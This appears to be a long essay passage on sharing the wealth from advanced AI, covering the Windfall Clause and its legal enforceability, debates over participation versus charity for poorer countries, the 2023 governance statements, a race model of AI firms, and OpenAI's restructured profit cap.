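In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that all humans might reasonably want a say over such powerful technology, and they sympathize with this view. But they "largely avoid discussing who ought to control advanced AI" and concentrate on who ought to benefit from it. They consider control the more complex question and hope their work on profits will be a useful start towards answering it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also separate benefit from control.

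In the version of the clause that pays in shares instead of cash, the shares would carry no votes. O'Keefe and colleagues chose this to avoid the legal and practical problems of transferring large stakes in a company. It probably also makes the clause easier for founders to accept, since they could give away much of the profit without losing control.

Suppose a fund for the world's poor holds 20 per cent of an AI company as nonvoting shares, and the company considers withdrawing a medical service from 30 poor countries to save money. The fund would receive a fifth of any resulting dividends but could not vote against the plan. With ordinary voting shares, it still could not block the plan alone, but it could join with other shareholders or help elect a director. Under Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill, a public commission would hold voting shares, but it would answer to Americans.

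O'Keefe and colleagues want beneficiaries to have a say in how the money is spent. They suggest that the public could elect some or all of the people who distribute it, that international organisations could influence spending, that individuals could sue over mismanagement, or that distributors could use new methods of finding consensus among very large groups. Any of these would make a fund more accountable, but they would matter only once there was money to distribute, and none would let beneficiaries influence which systems the company built, what it charged or whether it took precautions.

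This is a serious limitation by the report's own reasoning. One of its arguments for the clause is that great concentrations of wealth bring political and cultural power, which could let a few shareholders sway society for a long time. Under the illustrative windfall function, a signatory keeps at least half of every extra dollar, so its shareholders would still be rich enough to have that influence.

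One of the report's historical precedents also illustrates the critics' complaint. Union Minière offered money for social welfare and the colonial governor declined it, but the people of the Congo, whose land held the uranium, had no part in either decision.

### Speed

Broad participation could slow urgent decisions. If a company discovers that its new model can help someone make a pathogen, it may need to shut the model down within hours. A vote among the 193 members of the United Nations would take far longer, and a few governments might bargain over unrelated matters before agreeing. Png herself quotes a warning that inclusive governance can struggle to reach consensus or be swayed by vested interests.

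However, most decisions about AI are not emergencies, and an institution can have separate rules for those that are. A small safety panel could suspend a model for 30 days, and a wider body would have to approve any extension. Poorer countries would help choose the panel and write its rules in advance. This would protect people from a sudden danger without giving a few experts permanent control over every decision.

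Including more countries may also improve safety. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, argues that wider participation would stop companies from exploiting gaps between national rules, and that countries are more likely to see an agreement as fair if they helped to write it. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that countries such as India and Singapore, and coalitions of countries in the global South, could matter considerably in preventing an AI catastrophe. It bases this partly on how developers build and use advanced models, and partly on these countries' historical influence on international rules.

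People who are harmed early can also warn everyone else. Mohamed and colleagues ask why Cambridge Analytica's interference drew international attention only after it began to affect Western democracies. An institution where Kenyans and Nigerians, who were affected earlier, could raise an alarm might have exposed the company sooner. The example supports giving people a way to report harm and force an investigation, but it is less relevant to who should decide how to contain a dangerous model.

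### Governments and their citizens

Giving a government a vote does not necessarily give its people one. Kenya's national digital identity scheme required documents, such as birth certificates, that some ethnic and religious minorities had long found hard to get. Birhane warns that people left out of the scheme could struggle to find a job, register a business or travel. The Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took the government to court, arguing that the scheme violated the constitutional rights to privacy and equality. If the government alone had represented Kenya on an international AI board, the board might not have heard these objections.

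Png accepts that governments and citizens often have different aims, so she wants civil society, researchers and affected communities to take part alongside states. For example, Indigenous peoples who claim control over data about their communities may be in conflict with the government that represents them abroad. CARE International's *AI and the Global South* follows this wider approach by drawing on the experience of civil society organisations in 12 countries.

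But charities are not elected, and many depend on foreign donors. The best safeguard is probably to give different groups different powers. Governments could vote on budgets and treaties, while people who were harmed could complain to an independent body or go to court without their government's permission. Critics can also point out that a foreign company's directors represent Kenyans even less than the Kenyan government does, so the weakness of some governments is a poor reason to let the company decide.

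### Urgent need

Money can help people before anyone reforms an institution, and this is the strongest reply to critics of charity. A child who needs malaria treatment this year gains nothing from a board seat that her country may get in ten years. If a company offers $1 billion on the condition that it keeps control, refusing on principle could lead to deaths.

Png answers by citing the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who argued that the powerful need injustice to continue so that they can go on being generous, and that true generosity fights the causes of "false charity". Applied to AI, his argument is that payments may persuade the public to tolerate the concentration of power that makes them necessary. Windfall payments and public shareholdings both carry this danger, but it doesn't justify withholding the child's treatment. Recipients could take the money while campaigning for a vote,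 and could refuse any condition that they stop.

The critics also recognize that participation may change little. Png describes a "paradox of participation", in which an institution includes more people while the harm continues and the same people control the money and the agenda. She cites research that found little evidence that participation improves the lives of the most vulnerable in the long term. A seat without money may leave a country no better off than charity would. The choice between participation and charity is therefore partly a false one, and poorer countries have reason to demand both money and a seat.

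### Seats, votes and ownership

The number of seats can be a misleading measure of participation. A delegate with no technical staff, who receives a 300-page proposal the night before the vote, has little influence. For participation to matter, members need to be able to put items on the agenda, obtain a company's safety tests, pay for their own experts and take part while rules are being drafted. The Carnegie Endowment cites a 2020 count of 214 initiatives on AI ethics and governance, 58 per cent of which came from Europe and North America. According to Png, Africa's share was 1.4 per cent, which would be about three.

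How an institution counts votes matters as much as which countries have seats. In an institution with 100 member states that runs a shared data centre, ten rich members might pay 90 per cent of the costs. The other 90 might propose reserving a fifth of the computing power for the poorest members, while the ten propose raising usage fees. Each group would vote against the other's plan.

| Voting rule | Reserve computing power for the poorest | Raise fees |
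|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | Passes with 90% | Fails with 10% |
| Votes in proportion to contributions | Fails with 10% | Passes with 90% |
| Majorities of both states and contributions | Fails | Fails |

A double majority can favour the rich members even though neither group can overrule the other. When both proposals fail, the existing arrangement continues, and its terms may already benefit the rich. The founding agreement should therefore guarantee a minimum share for the poorest, so that they do not have to win a vote to get anything. Even one vote per state has limits, since the ten contributors could leave and stop paying.

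Local ownership would give countries power that does not depend on winning votes abroad. Png reports that non-African telecommunications companies own most of Africa's submarine cables, land-based fibre networks and data centres, and that many countries store sensitive data on foreign servers, for example in Ireland. Birhane cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses, which leaves local programmers to write additions to foreign products. She argues that imported AI creates dependence and makes it harder for local alternatives to develop.

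A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patients' records in the building. It can also adapt the model to local diseases if the licence allows it and someone has the skills. But few countries could afford to build every part of an AI system, and many still lack reliable electricity. For most countries, a more realistic aim is to own their data and the models they adapt, and to rent computing power from several suppliers so that no single supplier can dictate terms.

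Owning part of a company also does not guarantee control of it. Birhane gives the example of Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecommunications company. The Kenyan government owned 35 per cent, the British company Vodafone controlled 40 per cent, and mainly wealthy foreign investors held the rest. Safaricom paid out its 2019 profit of about $620 million as dividends. If these were proportional to shares, the government received about $217 million and the other investors about $403 million. Birhane presents this as wealth leaving a poor country, although the government's share was large. The case also shows that a state can earn a substantial income from a company without holding a majority of its votes.

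Local control does not always protect citizens either. Birhane describes a private surveillance network in Johannesburg whose software tends to flag Black people, especially manual workers, as behaving unusually. The people being watched would need the power to challenge the system, because transferring the servers or the shares to South African owners would not correct this problem.

### From Osaka to New Delhi

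Governments in the global South have sometimes refused to join international agreements. At the G20 summit in 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign the Osaka Track, an international declaration on data flows, because they did not think it reflected their interests. Mohamed and colleagues see this as evidence that richer countries were writing the rules. It also shows that large developing countries can resist such rules, though refusal might do much more harm to a small country that depends on one supplier.

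In 2025 governments asked for both resources and influence. In April the African summit in Kigali that proposed a $60 billion AI fund also called for data and computing capacity under African control. In July the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India and South Africa, met in Rio de Janeiro and called for the United Nations to lead the global governance of AI. That would give every UN member state a formal voice, but the global South has powerful suppliers of its own, including China. Png notes that observers describe Chinese digital investment both as a new form of colonialism and as an alternative to Western domination.

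In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits to be held in a developing country. Earlier ones were held in Britain, South Korea and France. India made wider access to AI resources one of its main themes, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi included national sovereignty over data among his principles for AI. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned against letting a few actors control algorithms and digital infrastructure, and again argued that the UN should have a leading role.

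The summit's declaration supported broader access to AI through voluntary cooperation, but it did not give poorer countries a vote in decisions by the companies or states that develop the most advanced systems. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, even while offering to help other countries adopt American technology.

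## How the windfall and development traditions met in 2023

By the time of the New Delhi summit, both AI companies and governments spoke of access for everyone. Much of that language dates from 2023. Within six months that year, OpenAI, a group of former world leaders and 28 governments all set out how the world should handle advanced AI. The windfall and digital-development traditions did not necessarily merge at that point, since people can use the same words without having read one another's work or agreeing on who should pay whom.

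### Where each tradition stood

The table compares the two traditions before 2023, using *The Windfall Clause* for the windfall tradition and the UN's digital cooperation plans of 2019 and 2020 for the development tradition.

| | Windfall tradition | Digital-development tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A few shareholders may capture most of the wealth from AI | Many people and countries cannot use digital technology |
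| Beneficiary | All of humanity | Mainly poorer countries and people who are offline |
| Thing shared | Money from extreme profits | Networks, digital services, open software and data |
| Time horizon | Whenever a firm earns a windfall; 2060 in the main example | Mostly by 2030 |

The two traditions were closer on who should benefit than they appear in the table, because O'Keefe and colleagues worried about poor countries as well as unemployed workers in rich ones. They quote an economic argument that new technology hurts low-income countries in two ways. It rewards skills, which makes cheap labour less of an advantage in manufacturing, and international supply chains make it harder for factories to replace other inputs with unskilled workers. O'Keefe and colleagues add that if automation destroys jobs in rich countries first, people there may buy less from poor ones.

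They therefore treated worldwide distribution as the sensible default, and asked whether poorer states should get more of the money or get it sooner. They also sketched an AI for Good Fund, with aims taken from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The UN plans had no equivalent proposal for extreme profits.

### The statements of 2023

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever started from a premise close to that of the windfall tradition. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They proposed an international authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict their use. They also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI, but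 said they did not yet know how to design such a process.

The three did not propose a way to share the profits. This is surprising, because OpenAI had helped fund the work on the Windfall Clause and hired its lead author, and Altman had published his own plan for a national dividend two years earlier.

The Elders, a group of former presidents and other independent leaders, came closer to joining the two traditions. In a statement at the end of the same month, they called AI an existential threat and also a way to improve health and education and advance the Sustainable Development Goals. They asked governments to have the UN's International Law Commission draft a treaty for a new AI safety agency, modelled partly on the IAEA. They also wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits, but did not propose a sum or a fund. The IAEA suits both aims as a model because it also works on both safety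 and sharing benefits.

A year later, in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, Robinson repeated the request for a safety body and looked forward to bold recommendations from the UN advisory body. The advisory body recommended a fund for AI capacity but no inspection agency. The UN took up the part of The Elders' request that resembled its existing development work and left the safety body for later.

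The Bletchley Declaration also addresses both danger and development. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, adopted it at a British summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023. They warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They also said that AI should benefit everyone, mentioned the digital divide, and welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. They agreed on a programme of safety work to identify risks and develop policies, but for development they only welcomed what others might do and promised no money.

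On the same day, 22 former foreign ministers in the Aspen Ministers Forum (2023) urged governments to limit AI's harms and "maximize the benefits to humanity". They said they were by no means experts on AI.

### Shared authors and citations

These statements show that the vocabulary had spread, but not where their writers had found it. The July 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues is more useful for tracing those sources, because it has a reference list and covers both access and catastrophic risk.

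Allan Dafoe co-wrote both the 2023 paper and *The Windfall Clause*. He worked on the clause at Oxford and had moved to Google DeepMind by 2023. He also wrote *Policy Desiderata*, another work in the windfall tradition, with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn. Other ties were looser. Miles Brundage commented on a draft of the clause and later co-wrote the 2023 paper, whose acknowledgements thank Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the clause. Robert Trager, another co-author of the 2023 paper, was affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had published the full report on the clause.

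Yet the 2023 paper's 51 references include neither *The Windfall Clause* nor anything by Bostrom. Ho and colleagues do cite two works whose authors include Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, who co-wrote the clause, but one is about regulating the most advanced models and the other about computing power. They also cite a study that Dafoe co-wrote on the 1946 plan to control nuclear technology. The clause's writers therefore influenced the paper through their work on safety and control.

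Ho and colleagues drew more openly on writing about development. They cite "Decolonial AI" twice to support the point that companies' products may not suit the values, languages or surroundings of the people who could gain most from them. This is a narrow use of an essay that is mainly about power. A shared employer may also partly explain the citation, since "Decolonial AI" had two authors who worked at DeepMind and the 2023 paper had three.

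Ho and colleagues' other references on development include a study of AI and the Sustainable Development Goals, a paper on technology transfer in Africa, and the mechanism through which the UN climate convention helps poorer countries obtain technology. They do not cite the UN's own plans for digital cooperation. For practical models, they look to vaccines, with Gavi as a leading example, and to nuclear fuel.

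They also name earlier calls for countries to develop advanced AI together or make it widely accessible. These came from the investor Ian Hogarth in the *Financial Times*, the Tony Blair Institute in London, a US commission on AI and national security, and a column in *Nature* about open-source models. None of the four belongs to the windfall tradition or is a UN development plan.

### How many proposals involved sharing

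*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) surveys proposals for new international AI bodies and sorts them by function. An earlier version of the review counted 47 proposals, and its summary table has 16 entries under enforcing standards or restrictions, 11 under joint research, and only four under distributing benefits or access. By this count, fewer than one proposal in ten had sharing as a main function.

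The count somewhat understates the interest in sharing, because most proposals are listed under only one function. MAGIC is listed under joint research, although its members would share the gains. The Elders' proposal is listed under both enforcement and distribution, while OpenAI's is listed under enforcement alone. An earlier proposal for an enforcement agency also aimed to increase AI's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity", a phrase from the IAEA's founding statute.

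A revised version of the review raises the total to 49 and discusses five proposals for sharing benefits or access, though these differ more than their shared category suggests.

- Stafford and Trager compare advanced AI to nuclear energy. When one country is far ahead, it can share technology with those that have little hope of catching up, in return for their agreement not to race. It could also share the wealth from AI instead.
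- The US National Security Commission on AI wanted the United States and its allies to fund AI abroad that was consistent with democratic values.
- The Frontier AI Collaborative would serve both development and safety.
- The Elders wanted an institution like the IAEA to make sure that poorer countries benefited.
- A researcher named Adan was preparing a "Fair and Equitable Benefit Sharing Model". The wording resembles that of the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement under which users of plants and other genetic resources share the benefits with the countries that supply them.

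Only Stafford and Trager's alternative is close to a windfall payment, and its purpose is to prevent a race. The main text of the review does not mention the Windfall Clause, but Maas and Villalobos covered new international institutions and the clause is a private contract, so less can be inferred from the omission. They also found that most proposals of every kind were vague about how the institution would work. This vagueness makes agreement easier, because almost anyone can support "sharing the benefits" when no payment is specified.

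### Who pays whom

By the end of 2023, people concerned with catastrophic risk and people concerned with development both spoke of access, inclusion and benefits for all humanity, but their plans would still move money in almost opposite directions. Under the Windfall Clause, a successful AI company would pay out part of its profits to benefit the world, while under the Frontier AI Collaborative, governments and aid programmes would pay AI companies for access or for developing suitable systems.

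Ho and colleagues mention Gavi's advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a vaccine at an agreed price if a company succeeds in making it. Like the Windfall Clause, these commitments are binding promises about something that does not yet exist, and they cost little if it never does. But they assure the company of a customer, whereas the clause takes part of a company's profit.

Suppose the company in the clause's main example, which would owe about $488 billion, also had a $10 billion contract to supply AI to poorer countries. Under the contract alone, it would be paid $10 billion and would only have to supply the AI. The two arrangements are compatible, and a windfall fund could pay for the contract, but Ho and colleagues did not combine them.

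The UN advisory body also proposed no formula for taxing or donating extreme profits, either in the seven functions in its interim report or in the seven recommendations in its final report. The nearest equivalent is Guterres's 2025 suggestion of voluntary donations from technology platforms, but these would come from ordinary business.

### Influence or the same events

The two groups may share language because each learned from the other, or because both were responding to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and to the models and warnings that followed it.

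The dates favour the second explanation. At least 25 of the 51 references in the July 2023 paper are to works dated 2023, including The Elders' statement and OpenAI's post. Ho (2023), introducing the paper to the public in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, presented it as a contribution to discussions inspired by growing awareness of AI. The Elders said that uncontrolled AI had gained "ever-greater salience" since their previous meeting in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues, in *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, called 2023 a "big bang" moment. Artigas co-chaired the UN advisory body with James Manyika, who also co-wrote that article.

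Many of the ideas, however, were ready before ChatGPT was released and the public became interested. The UN promised wider digital access in 2019 and proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020. Ho and colleagues discussed early work for their paper at a seminar in September 2022. The events of 2023 then gave supporters of these ideas an audience and a reason to publish.

The windfall literature may have influenced the paper even though the paper doesn't cite it. Dafoe could have remembered the clause without citing it, and a paper about international institutions had no particular reason to discuss a private contract. Five of the 11 authors also worked for or with Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such a clause might bind. That could have made the subject awkward, although nothing in the paper suggests that they deliberately avoided it.

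The network and fund proposed by the UN's advisory body continue the UN's earlier work on digital access so directly that this work is enough to explain them. The body did include a Google executive and an OpenAI employee, who could easily have heard of the Windfall Clause.

The citations support only the claim that some researchers on AI risk borrowed models and arguments from development work. They provide no evidence that the Windfall Clause shaped the 2023 plans for access, and shared events explain the sudden agreement in language better than influence does.

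The two lines of work came closer together afterwards. Five people who had worked on the 2023 paper, O'Keefe, Brundage, Trager, Gillian Hadfield and Yoshua Bengio, contributed to a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, which considers using compute policy to spread AI development across countries. Five months later, O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* made benefit sharing part of a bargain between states. By 2025, Wiaterek and Snoeij were using the Windfall Clause as their example of benefit sharing, and Dennis and colleagues had included both company profits and access to models in one typology.

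## Would the windfall money ever be paid?

The Windfall Clause would raise money only if a firm earned enough to owe a payment and then kept a promise it had made when earning that much looked unlikely.

### What firms would owe today

O'Keefe and colleagues put Apple's 2018 profits at about 0.06 per cent of gross world product, too little to owe anything under their brackets. Apple reported profits of about $133 billion before tax for the financial year that ended in September 2025, and the International Monetary Fund puts world output in 2025 at about $117 trillion. Apple's profits were therefore about 0.11 per cent of world output, just inside the second bracket, and it would owe 1 per cent of the $16 billion above the threshold, or about $160 million. Its profit after tax, about $112 billion, would have fallen below the threshold, but the clause applies to income before tax.

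The table applies the same brackets to other levels of profit in a $117 trillion world economy.

| Yearly profit before tax | Payment owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $200 billion | $830 million | 0.4% |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $1.17 trillion | $10.5 billion | 0.9% |
| $2 trillion | $176.5 billion | 8.8% |

The payments become large only once a signatory's profit exceeds $1.17 trillion, nearly nine times Apple's. Below that, it would give away less than 1 per cent of its profit.

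The firms that build the most advanced AI may also not be the first to earn windfall profits. If a laboratory takes in $60 billion from customers and spends $80 billion, including $50 billion on chips, it makes a loss and owes nothing. A chip maker that keeps half of its sales as profit would earn $25 billion from that laboratory. Chip makers and large technology platforms are therefore likely to reach the brackets before the laboratories do, and a clause that only laboratories had signed would not cover those profits.

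A laboratory can also delay profits for years by spending everything it earns on larger models, while its shareholders grow rich because the company's value rises. Basing the clause on market value would deal with this. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). If the brackets applied to that figure instead of to profits, OpenAI would owe about $7.4 billion a year, which it might have to pay in new shares, as companies would under Altman's American Equity Fund.

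### Subsidiaries, dividends and sales

A firm that owed money would have good reason to try to avoid paying. *The Windfall Clause* considers three ways it might do so, including assigning its profits to a subsidiary or sister company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's worldwide profits. Multinational companies often keep profits abroad to avoid American tax, but this wouldn't reduce what they owed under the clause, because the contract could cover foreign profits from the start.

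A signatory might instead pay out its profits as dividends before the distributor could collect. American law lets a company pay dividends only from what remains after its debts, and a binding windfall obligation would be one of those debts. This seems to answer the concern. John Bridge, who examined the clause under English law as a law student, also concludes in *England & Wales & Windfalls* that dividends are not a serious problem.

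The third way a company could avoid paying is to sell its valuable AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so the distributor would take its share. Shareholders would gain nothing from a sale at full value, and directors who sold for less would be failing in their duty to shareholders.

That answer assumes that the price reflects what the AI will earn. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, Bridge describes a shareholder who privately believes that one business unit has an 80 per cent chance of producing a windfall soon. The shareholder pushes the firm to sell the unit to another company for shares in that company, and the firm then gives those shares to its own shareholders. If the shares were worth $100 billion and the firm had no other profit that year, it would owe nothing. If the unit later earned $2 trillion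 a year, the distributor would miss out on about $176 billion a year, while the original shareholders would still profit through their new shares.

To reverse the sale, the distributor would have to prove that the unit was worth enough on the day of the transfer to trigger the clause, that the firm had broken the agreement deliberately or negligently, and that the buyer had acted in bad faith. English courts can undo a sale meant to put assets beyond a creditor's reach, but only if the price was far too low, and they protect buyers who acted honestly.

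Bridge suggests requiring the firm to give the distributor a day's notice before exchanging intellectual property for shares. The distributor could then ask a court to stop the transfer. This is more promising than a general duty to act in good faith, because a judge can check whether the firm sent a notice much more easily than what its directors believed. English courts have also often interpreted good-faith duties narrowly. A notice requirement still would not help if neither the firm nor the distributor realised how valuable the technology was.

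### What a court could award

When a contract is broken, English courts usually award damages, a sum meant to put the injured side where it would have been if the contract had been kept. They ignore losses that amount to "remote speculation". If a firm sold its technology years before any windfall, a judge might well find the lost payments too speculative to count. The low odds of a windfall, which make the clause cheap to sign, would then also keep the damages for breaking it low.

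Instead of awarding damages, a court can order the firm to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. But judges tend to refuse if they think damages are enough, and the standard example is a promise to pay money. They also won't force a firm to break a contract with an honest third party, such as the buyer of the business unit.

Bridge fears that signatories will therefore choose "efficient breach", which means breaking a contract because paying damages costs less than keeping it. Suppose a firm owes $176 billion, a lawsuit would cost it $1 billion, and it has a 60 per cent chance of being ordered to pay in full. Refusing to pay would cost it about $107 billion on average, roughly $70 billion less than paying. On these figures, refusing is cheaper unless the chance of being ordered to pay is above 99 per cent.

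The argument is too broad as it stands, since it would apply to almost any large debt, and most large companies pay their debts. Bridge acknowledges that he leaves out the goodwill a firm would lose by refusing to pay. If a refusal also cost the firm $50 billion in lost customers, staff and political support, refusing would benefit the firm only if its chance of losing in court were below 71 per cent. He also accepts that judges are unlikely to call a windfall speculative once the firm has earned it. The danger is greatest in the years just before that, when the firm can foresee the windfall but a court can't.

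Several of Bridge's remedies are meant to fix the value of the promise in advance. A panel of experts could estimate the damages instead of a judge, although the firm would want AI sceptics on the panel and would know more about its own prospects than any panel member. The contract could also state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic possibility, but he thinks a court would more likely than not strike this out as a penalty.

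Paying in shares looks stronger, because English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a firm to hand over something that money can't replace. O'Keefe later suggested issuing nearly worthless shares on the day of signing and holding them in trust. This would be safer still, because the distributor would already own the shares when the firm became rich. If the firm sold its technology, the trust could still be left with shares in an empty company, so it would need the right to approve major sales.

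Bridge stresses that he may have made mistakes and that an experienced barrister should check his work. His analysis also covers only English law, and a firm could choose another country's law. Even so, it shows a gap in the original report, whose legal sections mostly cover whether shareholders could stop a willing firm from paying, rather than the harder case of a firm that does not want to pay.

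### A signatory too rich to sue

In a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike compares what a firm and the clause's drafters could spend on lawyers. He imagines a firm with yearly profits of $11 trillion that could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for a single year. If the drafters had $10 million, the firm could outspend them by a million to one.

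Leike admits that he made the numbers up, and the $10 trillion is too high for the illustrative brackets. In today's economy, a firm with $11 trillion in profits would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that. This lowers the ratio to 200,000 to one, still far beyond anything he found in legal history. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two people over a leaflet, and they spent about £30,000 defending themselves, a ratio below a thousand to one.

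A commenter on Leike's critique replied that extra spending on a lawsuit helps less and less. Once a firm has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, the result depends on the judge and the facts. This is probably true of a trial, but a rich company can also search for loopholes before the trial and lobby for a change in the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues saw this danger too. They suggest that the firm agree to pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would help the firm in court, and that the distributor own part of the firm. The promise to pay fees would partly correct the imbalance if the money came in advance. The promise to share AI is weaker, since a firm that refuses to pay $2 trillion may also refuse to hand over its best legal software. They concede that no contract can solve the problem if a company becomes powerful enough to bribe or threaten judges.

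### Rivals that do not sign

Even a firm that intended to pay might lose the race to develop advanced AI because it had signed the clause. Investors choosing between two similar laboratories would prefer the one that could keep all its profits, so the clause might help less generous firms win. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. They tentatively suggest paying the distributor in shares and letting the firm sell new investors preferred shares, which have first claim on the windfall. New investors would then lose little, but the more money the firm raised this way, the less would be left for the distributor.

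Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, propose a simpler answer, in which the winner would owe money only if every competitor had signed. No firm could then lose ground to a rival outside the agreement, but any rival, including a foreign state laboratory, could block the clause by refusing to join.

Getting every firm to sign also creates a legal risk. British competition law prohibits arrangements between companies that distort trade, and can cover public announcements that signal a company's plans to its rivals. Bridge thinks it unlikely but possible that the authorities would object if laboratories publicly urged one another to sign. If they ruled against the laboratories, the clauses would be void in English law and the firms could be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. He advises signatories not to publicise the clause loudly,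 but keeping quiet would lose them much of the goodwill that is supposed to make signing worthwhile. He also suggests asking the regulator for its opinion first, which is free and would preserve the goodwill if the answer were favourable.

### Why competitors might join

Bova and colleagues add the windfall clause to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, firms give up safety for speed, and enmity, e, measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival. Bova and colleagues introduce the pledge, τ, which is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and donation enmity, here called d, which measures how much a firm dislikes seeing the money go to good causes. At d = 0, the firm values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps, and at d = 1, it considers the donation as bad as a disaster.

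The clause has two effects. It lowers the value of a safe win from 1 to 1 − τd, because the winner gives away part of the prize. It also lowers the enmity that drives the race, from e to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

because the losers, too, get some satisfaction from the donations.

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. In this version of the model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Its safety is therefore 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If both firms pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls to about 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72, which cuts the risk to 28 per cent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and its rival's from 0.20 to 0.47. The leader gains even though it gives away half its winnings, because disaster is much less likely.

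If the firms pledge the whole prize, none of them has a reason to race, so they all take full precautions and each gets 1 − d. A firm should therefore join if 1 − d is at least as high as the payoff it expects without a clause. The next table applies the paper's formulas to the five-team race discussed earlier, with μ = 1. The firms sign before they know anyone's capability and learn everyone's before choosing their safety levels.

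| Enmity | Risk of disaster without a clause | Expected payoff without a clause | Highest donation enmity at which firms join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 39% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.03 | 0.97 |

This is why Bova and colleagues find that firms join more readily when competition is more dangerous. In the last row, a firm expects almost nothing from the race, so even a donation it strongly dislikes is better. In the middle row, firms would join even if they would rather see a rival win than give the prize away. Firms also join more readily when there are more competitors or when differences in capability are smaller. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against deliberately making the race more dangerous to encourage signing, because the agreement might fall through.

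They also argue that firms would rarely want to leave once they knew who was ahead. If the leader in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2, had pledged everything, it would get 0.8 under the clause and 0.4 without it, so it would stay. But it would prefer to renegotiate, since a pledge of about 65 per cent would still guarantee full safety and leave it with 0.87.

A leader that is far ahead, the firm most likely to earn a windfall safely, has no such reason to stay. If its lead is at least as large as enmity, it takes full precautions anyway, and the clause only costs it money. The model implies that this happens 56 per cent of the time in the two-firm race that Bova and colleagues use as their typical case (μ = 2, e = 0.5). They acknowledge that such a leader is worse off under a clause, but they base their optimism about firms staying in on averages that include the closer races.

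Safety also depends on the size of the pledge. In the two-firm example, a pledge of a tenth would raise the leader's safety only from 0.40 to about 0.44. A tenth is about what the illustrative brackets take from a firm with profits of 2 per cent of gross world product. The large gains come from pledges far bigger than O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues call doubt about this the largest concern, and reply that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves. But that incentive ends with the race. Once a firm has built its AI safely, keeping the money no longer endangers anyone in the model, so the study gives firms very little reason to pay, even though it gives them a good reason to sign. Bova and colleagues leave several questions to future research, including races with more than one winner, repeated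 negotiation and competitors that are not firms.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI adopted something close to a windfall clause in 2019, when it set up a company to raise money. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, and any further profits were to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company.

OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* reports that investors can now earn unlimited returns, and that the change took 18 months of negotiation involving the attorneys general of two states. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares and kept control of the company. Microsoft holds 27 per cent, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants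 Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025).

The foundation exchanged a claim on extreme profits for a share of all profits. In a simplified example, investors can receive up to $100 billion in total and the nonprofit gets everything above that. If the company pays out $50 billion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the cap, but a 26 per cent stake would bring it $13 billion. If the company pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $900 billion under the cap and $260 billion from the stake. The stake pays the nonprofit more until total payouts reach about $135 billion. OpenAI's real caps were more complicated, but the exchange had the same general effect of leaving the foundation better off if OpenAI does fairly well and worse off in the extreme case for which the cap existed.

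The foundation can recover part of that loss through a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the warrant will bring "significant additional equity" if the share price has increased more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time of the restructuring, so it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion, assuming the number of shares stayed the same. The page does not give the number of extra shares the foundation would receive.

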